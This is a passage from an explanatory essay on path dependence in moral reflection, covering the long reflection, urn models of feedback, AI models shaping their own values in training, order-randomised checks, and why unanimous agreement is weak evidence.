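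Two difficulties remain. First, leaving a question open also has consequences. If the boxcar is already moving, an AI that waits for agreement lets the five die. Second, the programmers must choose the initial procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable choices may lead to different stable results. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points to see whether one result stands out. If several satisfactory results remain, he is content with any of them as long as the world is a good place to live.

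#### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first protect itself from catastrophe and then take its time to work out what kind of future to aim for. It would do nothing irreversible until then. People would do this reflecting themselves, perhaps over many generations, so the proposal doesn't depend on a machine's prediction of what they would conclude.

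Early influences would have the best chance of fading in a long reflection by all of humanity, because people would have time to return to every question and nobody would have to defend their first published view to protect a career. But humanity would go through the process only once. If everyone learned ethics from the same few cases, billions of people could share an early influence, and nobody free of it would be left to notice.

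Keeping communities separate would preserve different starting points, but it would also protect each community from criticism. As a compromise, groups could work through the questions separately, record their conclusions, and only then argue with each other. These records would show how much the groups had agreed before they influenced each other. Jurors can do something similar by writing down their verdicts before they discuss the case.

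#### Models that revise their own values

An AI model can also help shape its own moral judgments. In the study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, a small model compared its own arguments about moral dilemmas, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the ones it had preferred. Its existing preferences therefore helped determine its later ones, as a person's initial judgments do in reflective equilibrium.

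A standard example from probability theory shows how this kind of feedback can preserve early accidents. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. If the first two draws are both red, the urn is already three-quarters red, and the next draw will probably be red too. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different value each time the experiment is run, and every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

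Someone who watched only one urn would see the share of red settle near 70%, and might conclude that 70% was the correct answer. Training a model is far more complicated and may include outside corrections that the urn lacks, but the fact that a model's values have stopped changing still doesn't show that it would have reached the same values from a slightly different start.

### Checking for path dependence

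#### Restarting in a different order

The most direct check is to repeat the reflection with the cases in a different order. A person can't forget the cases, but a university could randomly assign students to courses that introduce Push before Switch or Switch before Push. If the two groups still differed after several years of study, the early influence would have persisted. If the difference had disappeared, that would be the first solid evidence for the optimists.

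Developers can easily restart a model's reflection from a copy saved before it began. They could give copies the same cases and arguments in different orders and compare the final principles. They would also need to give several copies the same order, to measure how much the principles vary when the order doesn't change.

Trying every order would be impossible, since ten cases can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. But a random sample is enough to find the conclusions that come up often. If 10% of orders lead to a rival conclusion, 20 restarts in random orders have about a 12% chance of missing it, and 30 have about a 4% chance.

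Philosophers have begun to apply this approach to formal models. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* reports simulations of Beisbart and colleagues' model with a wide range of settings and initial conditions. Such simulations can identify the conditions under which the starting point matters, but they can't show whether human reasoners meet them.

Some philosophers have proposed choosing the order of cases deliberately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a "directed" form of reflective equilibrium that does this. A good sequence might start with the clearest cases, so that firmer judgments guide less certain ones. But if the conclusion depends on the sequence, whoever chooses the sequence influences the conclusion, and should at least show where other reasonable sequences lead.

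#### New cases and new wordings

A principle may fit the cases someone has considered only because she adjusted it to fit them. Testing it on other cases can reveal this. Researchers could hold back half of a set of dilemmas during the reflection, then check whether the final principle agrees with careful judgments about the half they held back. They should also vary the wording of the new cases.

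The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that a principle might match a set of moral judgments by accident, just as a scientific generalisation can match a set of observations without being a law. He therefore wants background theories to support the principle on grounds that are at least partly independent of those judgments. Otherwise, the theories add nothing to the support the principle already had.

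The judgments about the new cases will also have order effects, so researchers should present the cases to many people in random order. They should also vary more than one irrelevant feature, since the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained became steadier in one respect but not in others.

#### Telling people about the effect

In the discussion below *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Aaron Maltais suggested explaining order effects to philosophers and letting them reconsider their answers. He thought that if they changed their minds, the problem might just be a lack of information.

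Schwitzgebel didn't know whether the explanation would reduce the effect or increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that stable answers wouldn't necessarily be a success, because they might be stable for reasons unrelated to the moral truth. For example, a philosopher who wants to appear unbiased could give Push and Switch the same score in every experiment, whatever she thinks of them.

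To guard against this, the experiment should compare people who first saw the cases in different orders. The explanation has removed some of the influence of order if it brings their verdicts closer together, but not if it only makes both groups more certain of what they said before.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose ten careful reasoners all reach the same conclusion about a yes-or-no moral question. If their judgments are independent, each has a 60% chance of being right, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of their answer are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

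But they may all have the same answer because of a shared influence, such as a textbook that presents Switch first. Suppose there is some chance that such an influence determined all ten answers at once, and that it leads to the right answer 60% of the time. The table shows how likely their unanimous answer is to be right:

| Chance of a shared influence | Chance that the unanimous answer is right |
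|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 62% |
| Certain | 60% |

Even a small chance of a shared influence removes most of the value of agreement. Ten independent people who each have only a 60% chance of being right will rarely all agree, so when ten people do agree, a shared influence is often the more likely explanation. If the chance of a shared influence is 10%, agreement among all ten is hardly better evidence than one person's judgment.

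Many professional philosophers learned the trolley problem from the same articles, in much the same order. Their agreement about Loop would be stronger evidence if some had learned the cases in the reverse order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter make a similar point about reflective equilibrium: two people may reach the same view because they made similar choices along the way, rather than because of anything about the subject.

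Several runs of one language model share the same training and differ only in the words that chance selects and in whatever the experimenter changes. If they agree in every order, the experimenter has good evidence that order doesn't determine the answer. But a bias from training would affect every run, so more runs would not reveal it. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, though they have probably learned from many of the same discussions of ethics.

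Disagreement is more informative, because shared training can't make two contrary answers both right.

Agreement is better evidence when a shared influence is unlikely to explain it. If people who learned Push first and people who learned Switch first began with different views and ended with the same one, their common training in those cases could not easily explain the agreement. They might have found a good argument, or one side might have prevailed because it had more professors, so it would help to know what changed their minds.
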